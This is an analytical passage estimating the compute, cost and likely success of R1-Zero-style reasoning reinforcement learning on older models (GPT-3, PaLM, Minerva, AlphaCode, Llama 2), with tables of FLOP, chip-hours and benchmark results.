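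Step 2 is nearly the same as the first half of the GRPO loop, but with 100 responses to each problem instead of DeepSeek's 16. Reasoning RL uses the labels to change the model that wrote the solutions, whereas Cobbe and colleagues used them to train a separate verifier. They kept the generator and verifier separate because further fine-tuning made the generator's solutions less varied, which left the verifier with fewer good candidates. They noted that combining the two models should be possible in principle.

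Sampling the solutions took little compute. OpenAI limited each solution to 400 tokens, so 750,000 of them contained at most 300 million tokens. Generating these with the 175-billion-parameter model takes at most 1.2 petaflop/s-days. Training a verifier of the same size on them takes several times as much, but the total is below 10 petaflop/s-days, or 0.3% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

OpenAI could also have afforded reasoning RL with solutions of this length. Even 5.3 million responses of 400 tokens each would have taken 34 petaflop/s-days on GPT-3, a little over half of InstructGPT's RL stage. At 10% utilisation, that is about 66,000 V100-hours, or $100,000 at Li's price. A first experiment could have been much smaller. OpenAI sampled 750,000 solutions for the verifier, and that number would have been enough for about 1,460 steps at R1-Zero's batch size. However, RL would have had to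 generate the solutions in stages because the model changes during training, and GPT-3 was weak at mathematics, so many groups might have had no correct answer.

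## PaLM and Google's budget in 2022

Google announced PaLM, short for Pathways Language Model, in April 2022. It has 540 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and took about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. Google designed and owned the chips PaLM ran on. By June, Google had a version of PaLM that specialised in mathematics.

### What PaLM cost to train

Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens. The standard formula gives 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three-quarters of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining later took. For the chip time, Lennart Heim, who studies the compute behind large models, quotes Google's paper. The run used 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for another 336 hours:

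**6,144 × 1,200 + 3,072 × 336 = 7.37 million + 1.03 million = 8.4 million chip-hours**

Converted by peak speed, that is 2.3 million H800-hours. The earlier figure of 2.0 million assumed that PaLM had reached V3's utilisation of 35%.

Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* reports 46% utilisation for PaLM, compared with 21% for GPT-3 and 30–40% for other large models of the time. At 46%, PaLM would have needed only about 5.5 million chip-hours. It used 8.4 million, which gives an average utilisation of 30%. The average is lower because the 8.4 million chip-hours include some downtime and repeated steps, while the 46% measures speed when training was running normally.

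One outside estimate from 2022 put the cost of PaLM's final training run at $9 million to $17 million, based on commercial cloud prices for the previous generation of TPU. The run used 8.4 million TPU-hours, so this works out to $1.07 to $2.02 per TPU-hour.

Google's own cost was probably lower. It has never sold TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues estimated the value of a TPU v4 at $5,176, the geometric mean of a low figure of $2,203, based on manufacturing costs, and a high one of $12,119, based on the price of a comparable GPU. Adding their estimates for the rest of the server and the network brings the total to about $10,400 per chip. At their depreciation rate, 8.4 million chip-hours would have used up $2.3 million of hardware value if the chips were a year old, or $3.2 million if they were new. Energy would bring the total to roughly $2.6 million to $3.6 million. Using the low and high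 chip values instead of the mean widens the range to about $1 million to $8 million.

These amounts cover only the final run. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* points out that Google first had to pay to develop several generations of TPU. Buying 6,144 chips at $10,400 each would have cost about $64 million, but Google could use them for many other projects.

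### An R1-Zero-sized stage on PaLM

On PaLM, 43 billion generated tokens would take 8 × 540 billion × 43 billion, or 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 7% of PaLM's pretraining compute, compared with 19% for the same stage on GPT-3. The share is lower because PaLM trained on 2.6 times as many tokens. Model size doesn't affect the share, since the parameter count appears in both formulas and cancels out. Google would probably have used PPO with a full-sized value model in 2022, which raises the share to about 13%.

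PaLM's context window of 2,048 tokens, the same as GPT-3's, was too short for the full stage, so the table includes a version with responses of 1,750 tokens. It also shows PaLM 62B, a smaller model that Google trained on roughly as much text. The costs use the cloud-based range of $1.07 to $2.02 per chip-hour and cover both utilisation rates.

| Model and mean response length | FLOP | Chip-hours at 3.5% utilisation | Chip-hours at 10% | Cost |
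|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, 8,000 tokens | 1.8 × 10²³ | 5.3 million | 1.9 million | $2.0–10.7 million |
| PaLM 540B, 1,750 tokens | 4.0 × 10²² | 1.2 million | 410,000 | $0.4–2.3 million |
| PaLM 62B, 8,000 tokens | 2.1 × 10²² | 610,000 | 215,000 | $0.2–1.2 million |
| PaLM 62B, 1,750 tokens | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 134,000 | 47,000 | $50,000–270,000 |

The full stage on PaLM 540B would have taken between 22% and 63% of the chip-hours that Google used for pretraining. With 6,144 chips, it would have finished in about 13 days at 10% utilisation, or 36 days at 3.5%. Using the 62B model instead would have cut the chip-hours by a factor of almost nine. A cautious team would have started with that model or the 8B version, and moved to the largest model only after some success.

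PaLM was also better suited to generating text than GPT-3. In a standard transformer, each attention head stores its own record of every earlier token, so long responses would have quickly filled the memory of GPT-3's chips. PaLM used multi-query attention, in which all the heads in a layer share one record. An unfinished response takes about 0.12 megabytes of memory per token on PaLM, compared with 4.7 on GPT-3.

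A group of 64 TPU v4 chips, with 32 gigabytes each, could hold PaLM's parameters and about 1,000 responses of 8,000 tokens. A TPU v4 can perform about 230 operations in the time needed to fetch one byte, so a few hundred simultaneous responses would keep its arithmetic units busy. Communication between the 64 chips and waiting for the longest responses would reduce the speed, but 10% still looks like a fair expectation for PaLM, whereas for GPT-3 it was close to the best case.

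### Minerva: PaLM trained on mathematics

In 2022, Google gave PaLM a second stage of training, described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained the three sizes of PaLM further on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics, and called the resulting models Minerva. The training objective was still to predict the next token, so Minerva learned from existing mathematical text and not from its own attempts at solving problems.

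According to the paper, the 540B model trained for 29 days on a "v4-1024". The number in this name appears to count processor cores, of which each chip has two, so the machine would have had 512 chips. The utilisation figures support this reading, because halving the numbers in the names puts the 8B and 62B runs both at about 40%, close to the 44–56% that Google measured in its TPU v4 benchmarks. Without the halving, both would be at about 20%. The chip-hours and FLOP below use the halved chip counts.

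| Model | Further training | TPU v4 chip-hours | FLOP | MATH score before | After | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 164 billion tokens | 21,500 | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| Minerva 62B | 109 billion tokens | 104,000 | 4.1 × 10²² | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| Minerva 540B | 26 billion tokens | 356,000 | 8.4 × 10²² | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Converted by peak chip speed, Minerva 540B's 356,000 chip-hours equal about 99,000 H800-hours, nearly the same as the 101,000 that DeepSeek later used for R1-Zero. The three Minerva models together took the equivalent of 134,000 H800-hours, compared with 147,000 for all of R1. Google had therefore already used about as much chip time to improve PaLM at mathematics and science as R1's training required. On the same basis, R1's GPU-hours equal about 6% of PaLM's pretraining time. Minerva 540B used over six times as many FLOP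 as R1-Zero in similar chip time, because next-token training uses the chips more efficiently than reinforcement learning does.

The last column of the table shows results from majority voting, which takes the most common of many answers. DeepSeek later used the same method for R1-Zero's best AIME score. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 64 samples per problem from the 540B model and 256 from each of the smaller ones. Evaluating the 62B model on the 5,000 test problems in MATH therefore meant generating about 1.28 million solutions. That is nearly a quarter as many as R1-Zero produced in its entire RL run, though Minerva's solutions were much shorter, with a limit of 512 tokens.

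As in reasoning RL, a program then compared each final answer with the correct one, treating equivalent forms such as 1/√3 and √3/3 as equal. A solution with bad reasoning can pass this check if it happens to reach the right answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues read a sample of the 62B model's solutions and found bad reasoning in about 8% of those with correct answers, and in 30% on the hardest problems. R1-Zero's reward had the same weakness because it was also based on the final answer.

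With solutions as short as Minerva's, RL would have taken less compute than the training Google had already done. Generating 5.3 million responses of 512 tokens and training on them would take the 62B model 14,000 chip-hours at 10% utilisation, or 39,000 at 3.5%. That is at most 38% of the chip-hours used to turn PaLM 62B into Minerva 62B, and would cost $15,000 to $80,000 at the same cloud prices. The 540B model would need 120,000 to 340,000 chip-hours, no more than Minerva 540B's own training took.

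It is harder to say whether RL would have worked. Given 256 attempts at each MATH problem, Minerva 62B produced at least one correct final answer for 84.5% of the problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the share would still be above 68% without the solutions that were right by luck. RL would therefore have had correct solutions to reinforce, though on some problems only after many attempts. The researchers also fine-tuned Minerva 8B on the worked solutions supplied with MATH but saw no improvement, which suggests that training it on more human solutions of that kind would have helped little. They reported no experiment with RL on the model's own attempts.

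### AlphaGo Zero: RL at this scale in 2017

Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owned DeepMind, which had worked on large-scale RL since before OpenAI's Dota 2 project. In 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Later estimates put its compute at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly two-thirds of GPT-3's. That is slightly more than the full R1-Zero-sized stage would take on PaLM 540B.

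DeepMind did not disclose how many machines played AlphaGo Zero's training games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, a post on a personal blog, estimates the number for the shorter of two training runs, which lasted three days. The program played 4.9 million games and spent about 0.4 seconds on each move. The post assumes 211 moves per game, which would have required 1,595 machines with four TPUs each. Renting those 6,380 TPUs for three days at the March 2018 price of $6.50 an hour would have cost about $3.0 million.

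The longer run lasted 40 days and included 29 million games, with a network about twice as deep. By the same calculation, it would have cost around $35 million. These are prices for an outside customer, and DeepMind would have paid much less for chips its parent company made. Even at a tenth of that price, the longer run would have cost more than ten times the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1.

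Alphabet was thus willing to devote thousands of chips to RL when the goal was clear and a computer could check the result. But it is much easier for an untrained program to start learning Go than mathematics. When a program plays itself at Go, one side wins every game, so even random play produces a winner to learn from, whereas a group of responses to a hard mathematics problem may contain no correct one. AlphaGo Zero also used a search procedure to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, then trained the network to imitate them. Its success was a reason to try RL on reasoning, but offered little guidance on how to do it with text.

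### AlphaCode: a million attempts per problem

AlphaCode came closer to reasoning RL. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe how DeepMind built this system for programming contests, where a program must pass a set of hidden tests. They pretrained language models on public code and fine-tuned them on contest problems. To solve a new problem, AlphaCode goes through three further steps:

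1. Generate a very large number of programs, up to a million per problem.
2. Run each program on the example tests in the problem statement and discard those that fail, which removes about 99%.
3. Group the remaining programs by how they behave on further inputs, and submit at most ten, starting with one from each of the largest groups.

AlphaCode, whose largest model has 41 billion parameters, ranked on average around the middle of the field in ten recent programming contests. A million attempts at each of the 117 validation problems make 117 million programs, 22 times the number of responses in R1-Zero's RL. Each program could be at most 768 tokens long, so generating them all took at most 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a little over half of R1-Zero's total. Li and colleagues give only a rough figure of "hundreds of petaFLOPS days" for the project's training and sampling, compared with about 150 petaFLOPS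 days for R1-Zero.

DeepMind had also built much of what RL on code requires. Its data set contained 13,328 training problems with automatic tests, and a large part of the work went into making those tests reliable. In the raw data, 62% of the solutions that passed were wrong. After DeepMind generated additional tests and removed problems with too few, the figure fell to 4%. Many slow programs still passed, so 46% of accepted solutions were wrong or too slow.

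Improving through sampling alone soon took a lot of computation. With clustering, the largest model solved 21.0% of the validation problems from a thousand samples each and 34.2% from a million, a gain of 13 percentage points for a thousand times the computation. The developer also has to repeat that computation for every new problem. RL uses the computation during training instead, so that later attempts are more likely to succeed.

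DeepMind trained AlphaCode partly with GOLD, a form of RL that learns from a fixed collection of solutions and concentrates on those to which the model already assigns a high probability. Human contestants wrote these solutions. DeepMind also had programs generated by the model and tests to check them, but it did not reward the model for the programs that passed.

The effect such a reward would have had is uncertain. On average, only 0.73% of the largest model's programs passed even the example tests. At that rate, about 11% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a passing program. The rate varied widely between problems, so DeepMind could have started with the easier ones, much as Nvidia later did with Llama-Nemotron Ultra.

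## Llama 2 and open models in 2023

OpenAI and Google never released the parameters of GPT-3 or PaLM, so nobody outside the two companies could have tried reasoning RL on them. In early 2023, Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of base models with up to 65 billion parameters. In July it released Llama 2, which had up to 70 billion parameters and which almost anyone could download and train further. University groups and small companies could then try RL on a capable model without paying for its pretraining.

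### What Llama 2 cost to train

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists the GPU-hours for each model size, all on 80-gigabyte A100s. Each model was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The other columns are calculated, using the same price of $1 to $2 per A100-hour as for the small replications.

| Model | A100-hours (disclosed) | FLOP | Utilisation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 184,320 | 8.4 × 10²² | 41% | $0.2–0.4 million |
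| Llama 2 13B | 368,640 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 38% | $0.4–0.7 million |
| Llama 2 34B (not released) | 1,038,336 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 35% | $1.0–2.1 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 1,720,320 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 43% | $1.7–3.4 million |
| Total | 3,311,616 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 40% | $3.3–6.6 million |

The price range roughly matches the hourly cost of an A100 at the time. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of a machine with eight A100s at just under $200,000 to buy, or about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon's cloud for five years. With constant use over five years, each chip costs $0.57 an hour to own, before electricity and staff, or $1.86 an hour to rent.

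Training the 70B model cost Meta, which owned its chips, about $2 million by the depreciation method of Cottier and colleagues. This estimate assumes a price of $25,000 per A100 and adds 23% for the network that links the machines.

Pretraining the 70B model took the equivalent of about 540,000 H800-hours, converted by peak GPU speed. R1-Zero's 101,000 hours are a little under a fifth of that. The earlier figure of 670,000 assumed V3's utilisation of 35%, but Meta's was higher.

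### An R1-Zero-sized stage on Llama 2

Reinforcement learning on 43 billion generated tokens would take 8 × 70 billion × 43 billion, or 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, for Llama 2 70B. That is 3% of the model's pretraining compute. The share is higher for PaLM (7%) and GPT-3 (19%), which were trained on far less text. PPO with a full-sized value model would raise Llama 2's share to 5%.

Llama 2 can process 4,096 tokens at once, twice as many as GPT-3 or PaLM but still too few for responses averaging 8,000 tokens. The table therefore includes a version with 3,500-token responses. The costs cover both utilisation rates and hourly prices of $1 to $2.

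| Model and mean response length | FLOP | A100-hours at 3.5% utilisation | A100-hours at 10% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, 8,000 tokens | 2.4 × 10²² | 610,000 | 210,000 | $0.2–1.2 million |
| 70B, 3,500 tokens | 1.0 × 10²² | 265,000 | 93,000 | $93,000–530,000 |
| 7B, 8,000 tokens | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 61,000 | 21,000 | $21,000–120,000 |
| 7B, 3,500 tokens | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 27,000 | 9,300 | $9,300–53,000 |

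The full stage on the 70B model would have taken 12% to 35% of the chip time Meta spent pretraining it. The percentages for the 7B model are almost the same.

For the 70B model, 10% utilisation is a realistic target. The model uses grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share one record of the earlier tokens, so an unfinished response takes up about 0.33 megabytes of memory per token, compared with 4.7 for GPT-3. One machine with eight A100s could hold the model and more than 400 responses of 3,500 tokens each, and about 150 at a time are enough to keep an A100's arithmetic units busy. The 7B model does not use grouped-query attention and needs about 0.52 megabytes per token, more than the 70B model. A single A100 could hold the 7B model and only about 36 responses of that length.

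### What Meta spent on human feedback

Meta was already running RL on the 70B model in 2023, but to train the chat version, Llama 2-Chat, on human preferences rather than to improve reasoning. It collected 1,418,091 human judgements of which of two responses was better and used them to train reward models, which predict how much people will like a response. For most of the project, Meta then sampled several answers to each prompt, picked the one a reward model scored highest and fine-tuned on it. Replacing the reward model with a program that checks final answers would make this a simple form of reasoning RL.

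Late in the project Meta added PPO, which ran for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each. The total was about 100,000 to 200,000 responses, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. An iteration on the 70B model took about 330 seconds, so the PPO run lasted about 18 to 37 hours. Touvron and colleagues don't say how many GPUs it used, but even on 1,000 A100s it would have used at most about 2% of the model's pretraining GPU-hours.

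Those 330 seconds per step also suggest that the software still had much room for improvement. DeepSeek needed 69 seconds per 512 responses for R1-Zero, even though its responses were thousands of tokens long and those in Meta's preference data averaged 234. At Meta's pace, R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would have taken 40 days. The number and type of chips may explain part of the difference, but Touvron and colleagues also report that their method of splitting the model across chips at first made generation about 20 times slower. They fixed this by gathering a complete copy of the model on each machine before generating.

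The human judgements probably cost more than the computation. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, written within days of the release, Nathan Lambert estimated that Meta had paid about $8 million for them, revising an earlier figure of $20 million because he had miscounted the turns in each conversation. He put the cost of the whole project at $20 million to $45 million. A blog post, *The Economics of Alignment*, estimates only $0.30 to $0.67 per comparison, or $0.4 million to $1.0 million for Meta's data. That seems too low. At $0.67 per comparison, an annotator earning $15 an hour would have had less than three minutes to write a prompt, read two responses and choose between them, even if the company that employed them took nothing.

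Reasoning RL does not need preference judgements. By Lambert's estimate, Meta spent at least six times as much on preference data as the full R1-Zero-sized stage would have cost on the 70B model. Even at the low estimate, Meta's spending would have covered the version with 3,500-token responses at 10% utilisation.

### What open weights changed

The large language models that other organisations released before Llama 2 were poor at mathematics. Touvron and colleagues tested several base models on the grade-school problems in GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH. Averaged over the two sets, MosaicML's MPT-30B scored 9.1% and Falcon-40B, another open model of 2023, scored 12.6%. The largest LLaMA scored 30.8% and Llama 2 70B scored 35.2%. On GSM8K alone, Llama 2 70B, which was free to download, scored 56.8%, about the same as PaLM's 56.5%.

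LLaMA's licence allowed only non-commercial use. Llama 2's also allowed commercial use, as *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) notes, though Meta excluded companies with more than 700 million users. The difference mattered less for research than for business, because a university could have run RL experiments under either licence.

Without these releases, a university group would have had to pretrain a model itself. Training the smallest Llama 2 model took 184,320 A100-hours, or 960 days on a machine with eight A100s. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from speed tests that such a machine could reproduce Pythia-6.9B, an older model trained on much less text, in 77 days. Few groups could have kept a machine for 77 days, and the resulting model would have been much worse at mathematics than Llama 2.

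### What a university group could run

Khandelwal and colleagues also asked academics what hardware they could use for a single project. In April 2024, 50 researchers at 35 institutions answered, most of them doctoral students. They could typically use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and the better-equipped could keep them for weeks. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. The team recruited respondents by word of mouth and social media, so the sample may not be representative. Unequal access was already a common concern in 2023, when *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues) reported a survey of 312 people about it.

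Four A100s running for five days provide 480 A100-hours, and eight running for four weeks provide about 5,400. The next table compares RL runs on a 7B model with those two budgets.

| RL run on a 7B model | A100-hours | 480-hour budget | 5,400-hour budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The size of Oat-Zero-7B's run | 216 | yes | yes |
| 5.3 million responses of 400 tokens | 1,100–3,000 | no | yes |
| 5.3 million responses of 3,500 tokens | 9,300–27,000 | no | no |
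| Full R1-Zero-sized stage | 21,000–61,000 | no | no |

Many respondents had weaker chips than the A100. One of the most popular was the RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory and less than a quarter of the A100's speed. Standard training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a 7B model. These groups would therefore have had to use LoRA, as the Tina project later did.

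For the 70B model, the same rule gives 1,120 gigabytes, the entire memory of 14 A100s, before counting any responses. Training it would require at least two linked machines, and 41% of respondents said their institution's cluster could not run a job across several machines. A well-equipped university group in 2023 could therefore have tried reasoning RL on a small Llama 2 model with short responses, but it could not have repeated R1-Zero at any model size, and in most cases it could not have trained the 70B model.

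### Reasoning RL on Llama 2 in early 2024

Ten months before DeepSeek released R1, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared several methods of training Llama 2 7B and 13B on GSM8K in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. They mainly used a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Several of them worked at Meta at the time.

One was PPO, with four responses to each question and LoRA to save memory. Another was expert iteration, which works in rounds:

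1. Sample 96 solutions to each training problem.
2. Discard the wrong ones and the duplicates.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the rest, and use the result to sample the next round.

Havrilla and colleagues ran both methods from two starting points. One was a model whose only example solutions were the two in its prompt, and the other was the same model after fine-tuning on GSM8K's human-written solutions. The table gives the share of test problems the model solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 96 attempts.

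| Training | 7B, one attempt | 13B, one attempt | 7B, any of 96 | 13B, any of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (two examples in the prompt) | 5% | 3% | 22% | 27% |
| Expert iteration | 31% | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| PPO | 32% | 41% | 50% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Fine-tuning, then expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |

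RL raised the 13B model's score from 3% to 41% with no human solutions beyond the examples in the prompt, which put it within seven points of the model fine-tuned on thousands of human solutions. The gain in mathematical skill was smaller than this increase suggests, because RL was partly teaching the models to answer in the expected form. Touvron and colleagues' results imply that the base models solve at least 14.6% and 28.7% of GSM8K problems when the prompt contains eight examples.

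PPO reached its best accuracy after about 30,000 responses without the fine-tuning and 60,000 with it, roughly 1% of the number used for R1-Zero. Training took about a day, but the number of GPUs is undisclosed, so the compute is estimated here by assuming 300 tokens per response. PPO trained on each response four times and compared it with a reference model, which raises the multiplier to about 28 FLOP per parameter per token. On the 13B model, 60,000 responses then take about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of R1-Zero's compute. At 5–20% utilisation, this is 30 to 120 A100-hours.

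The number of samples that expert iteration needed is less clear. Havrilla and colleagues give a maximum of about a million, but their calculation, 5 × 4 × 7,000, comes to 140,000. With 96 samples per problem instead of 4, five rounds would generate about 3.4 million samples.

More compute would probably not have helped this setup much. Expert iteration from the fine-tuned model used about ten times as many samples as PPO, but it stopped improving after two rounds and finished only two to four points ahead. Using more detailed rewards and starting the model partway through a worked solution both added little. Havrilla and colleagues blame a lack of exploration, meaning that the models kept sampling solutions similar to those they already knew. As evidence, they report that a 7B model fine-tuned only halfway scored lower than the fully fine-tuned model, 36% against 41%, but found more distinct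 correct solutions per problem, 3.7 against 2.9. After PPO, the two were almost level at 43% and 44%.

Later studies reached different conclusions about how general this limit is. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that current methods do not extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, found the opposite for a 24B model from Mistral. RL raised the share of competition problems it solved by 13 to 30 percentage points, even when it was allowed up to 128 attempts per problem. That model is from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about whether Llama 2 could have improved as much.

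### Current methods on a model from 2023

Havrilla and colleagues used short word problems and their own PPO settings, so the plateau they found might be due to the method as much as the model. Applying a current training recipe to Llama 2 or an older model would test this. A brief literature search found no such run, though one may exist.

The nearest substitute is another experiment in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. Zeng and colleagues applied GRPO to ten base models, including Mistral-7B-v0.1, which was released two months after Llama 2. They trained on roughly 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only correct answers.

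| Test | Mistral-7B-v0.1 before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 21.2% | 75.0% |
| MATH-500 | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| AMC 2023 (easier competition problems) | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| AIME 2024 (average of 32 attempts) | 0.0% | 0.2% |

This is a large improvement on grade-school problems. A 7B model from 2023 scored well above both the 56.8% that Llama 2 70B had scored without RL and the 53% that was Havrilla and colleagues' best result with one attempt per problem. Some of the gain again came from learning to follow the format and stop at the end of an answer, which the base model did badly. Mistral's model may also have been a better starting point than Llama 2 7B, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the new recipe.

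The improvement was far smaller on competition problems, and Mistral-7B did not start to reason as R1-Zero had. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for behaviours such as checking an answer or backing out of a failed approach. These were rare in Mistral-7B's responses at the start and did not become more common. Many of its responses hit the length limit, and these were gibberish in a mixture of languages. Most of the other nine models, trained with the same settings, did not break down this way.

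One run on one 7B model is not enough to establish what a 70B model from the same year would have done. Generating 750,000 responses of 1,000 tokens with Llama 2 70B and training on them would take about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 3,700 to 10,700 A100-hours. At $1 to $2 an hour, this test would cost only $3,700 to $21,000. The most likely reason for the gap in the literature is that better base models are now free, so hardly anyone has a practical use for a Llama 2 that reasons.

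## Whether compute limited the base model

Nobody appears to have run a current RL recipe on GPT-3, PaLM or Llama 2 70B. The next best evidence comes from newer base models pretrained with about as much compute, and each of the three older models has a close match.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining FLOP | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
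| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2024 | 3.1 billion | 18 trillion | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5,800 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 7.6 billion | 18 trillion | 8.2 × 10²³ | 2,400 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 400 |

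The FLOP column uses the standard pretraining formula. The entries for the two Qwen models use 18 trillion tokens, the figure Alibaba gives for the Qwen2.5 family as a whole. If Alibaba trained the smaller models on fewer tokens, they took less compute than the table shows, and the contrast with the older models would be greater.

Reasoning RL worked on all three of the newer models. In TinyZero, Qwen2.5-3B learned to solve Countdown puzzles, although the 0.5B version failed. Zeng and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH-500, and from 0.3% to 15.6% on AIME 2024 (averaged over 32 attempts). DeepSeek used RL to turn V3 into R1-Zero.

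The amount of pretraining compute does not seem to have decided whether RL could work. GPT-3 and Qwen2.5-3B used about the same amount, but GPT-3's mathematics scores suggest that it would have been a worse starting point. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the MATH problems and reported that GPT-3 solved 5.2% of them. PaLM solved 8.8%, and Llama 2 70B's published averages imply about 13.6%. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model that Zeng and colleagues trained, scored 15.8% on MATH-500 before RL and 34.4% after it. By the same formula, pretraining that model took about 5.3 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's compute.

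Qwen's pretraining data probably included many of the MATH-500 problems, but that can't explain the model's results on Countdown or on competitions held after pretraining ended.

### Where the compute went

GPT-3 and PaLM were very large models trained on relatively little text for their size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the best language model by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. By this rule, the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 two years earlier would have produced a better model with about 51 billion parameters and one trillion training tokens.

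Alibaba trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models take less compute to run. They also take less to train with RL. An RL stage the size of R1-Zero's would take about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP on Qwen2.5-3B and 6.0 × 10²² on GPT-3, 57 times as much, although pretraining the two models took the same amount of compute.

The ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't explain the difference in mathematics, however. Llama 2 70B was close to the recommended ratio, so it should have been the better model for its compute, yet Qwen2.5-7B far outscored it. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, allows a cleaner comparison because it is close to Qwen2.5-7B in size, age and compute. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Zeng and colleagues trained both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with the same RL settings.

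| Test | Llama-3.1-8B before RL | After | Qwen2.5-7B before RL | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.7% | 79.2% | 88.2% | 91.7% |
| MATH-500 | 13.6% | 23.0% | 64.6% | 78.2% |
| AIME 2024 (average of 32 attempts) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 15.6% |

The most likely cause is the two companies' choice of training text. GPT-3's training data was about four-fifths web pages, with books and Wikipedia making up the rest, and OpenAI added no separate collection of mathematics or code. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3's data contained a substantial amount of both, including many examples of step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek says this material enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could then pick the good ones.

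Developers have also changed when they use their best training data. Many now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and RL, where the model keeps learning to predict text, but from a smaller, carefully chosen collection. The name reportedly comes from a 2024 OpenAI job description, but Google did much the same with Minerva in 2022, using about 3% as much compute as PaLM's pretraining.

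Architecture accounts for part of the difference between PaLM and V3. V3's mixture-of-experts design cuts the arithmetic per token to about a fifteenth of PaLM's, so DeepSeek could train on 19 times as much text with only a third more compute.

### DeepSeek's failures with smaller models

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that, before using V3, DeepSeek tried RL on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, and that neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their responses grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves without solving more problems. The team then tried three larger models, all of which improved substantially. DeepSeek concluded that how well RL works on a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity.

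The paper's references identify the larger models but not the two small ones, so the ranges below cover the likely candidates, which are DeepSeek's models of those sizes and, for the 7B model, also Qwen2.5-7B. All the FLOP figures are calculated from the developers' published token counts.

| Base model | Effect of RL on AIME | Pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16B mixture-of-experts, unnamed | no meaningful gain | 0.3–0.8 × 10²³ |
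| 7B dense, unnamed | no meaningful gain | 0.8–8.2 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V2, 230B mixture-of-experts | substantial gain | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B mixture-of-experts | substantial gain | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-32B, dense | substantial gain | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |

PaLM would belong with the successes if judged by compute alone. Llama 2 70B used slightly less compute than the smallest success, and GPT-3 is in the uncertain range between the failures and the successes. All three older models have more active parameters than any model in the table, so a lack of parameters would not have held them back.

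A later experiment in the same paper shows that a small model can succeed. DeepSeek applied about 10,000 RL updates to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 and 18.1% of AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Alibaba released the base model before the 2025 competition, so the model cannot have memorised that year's problems.

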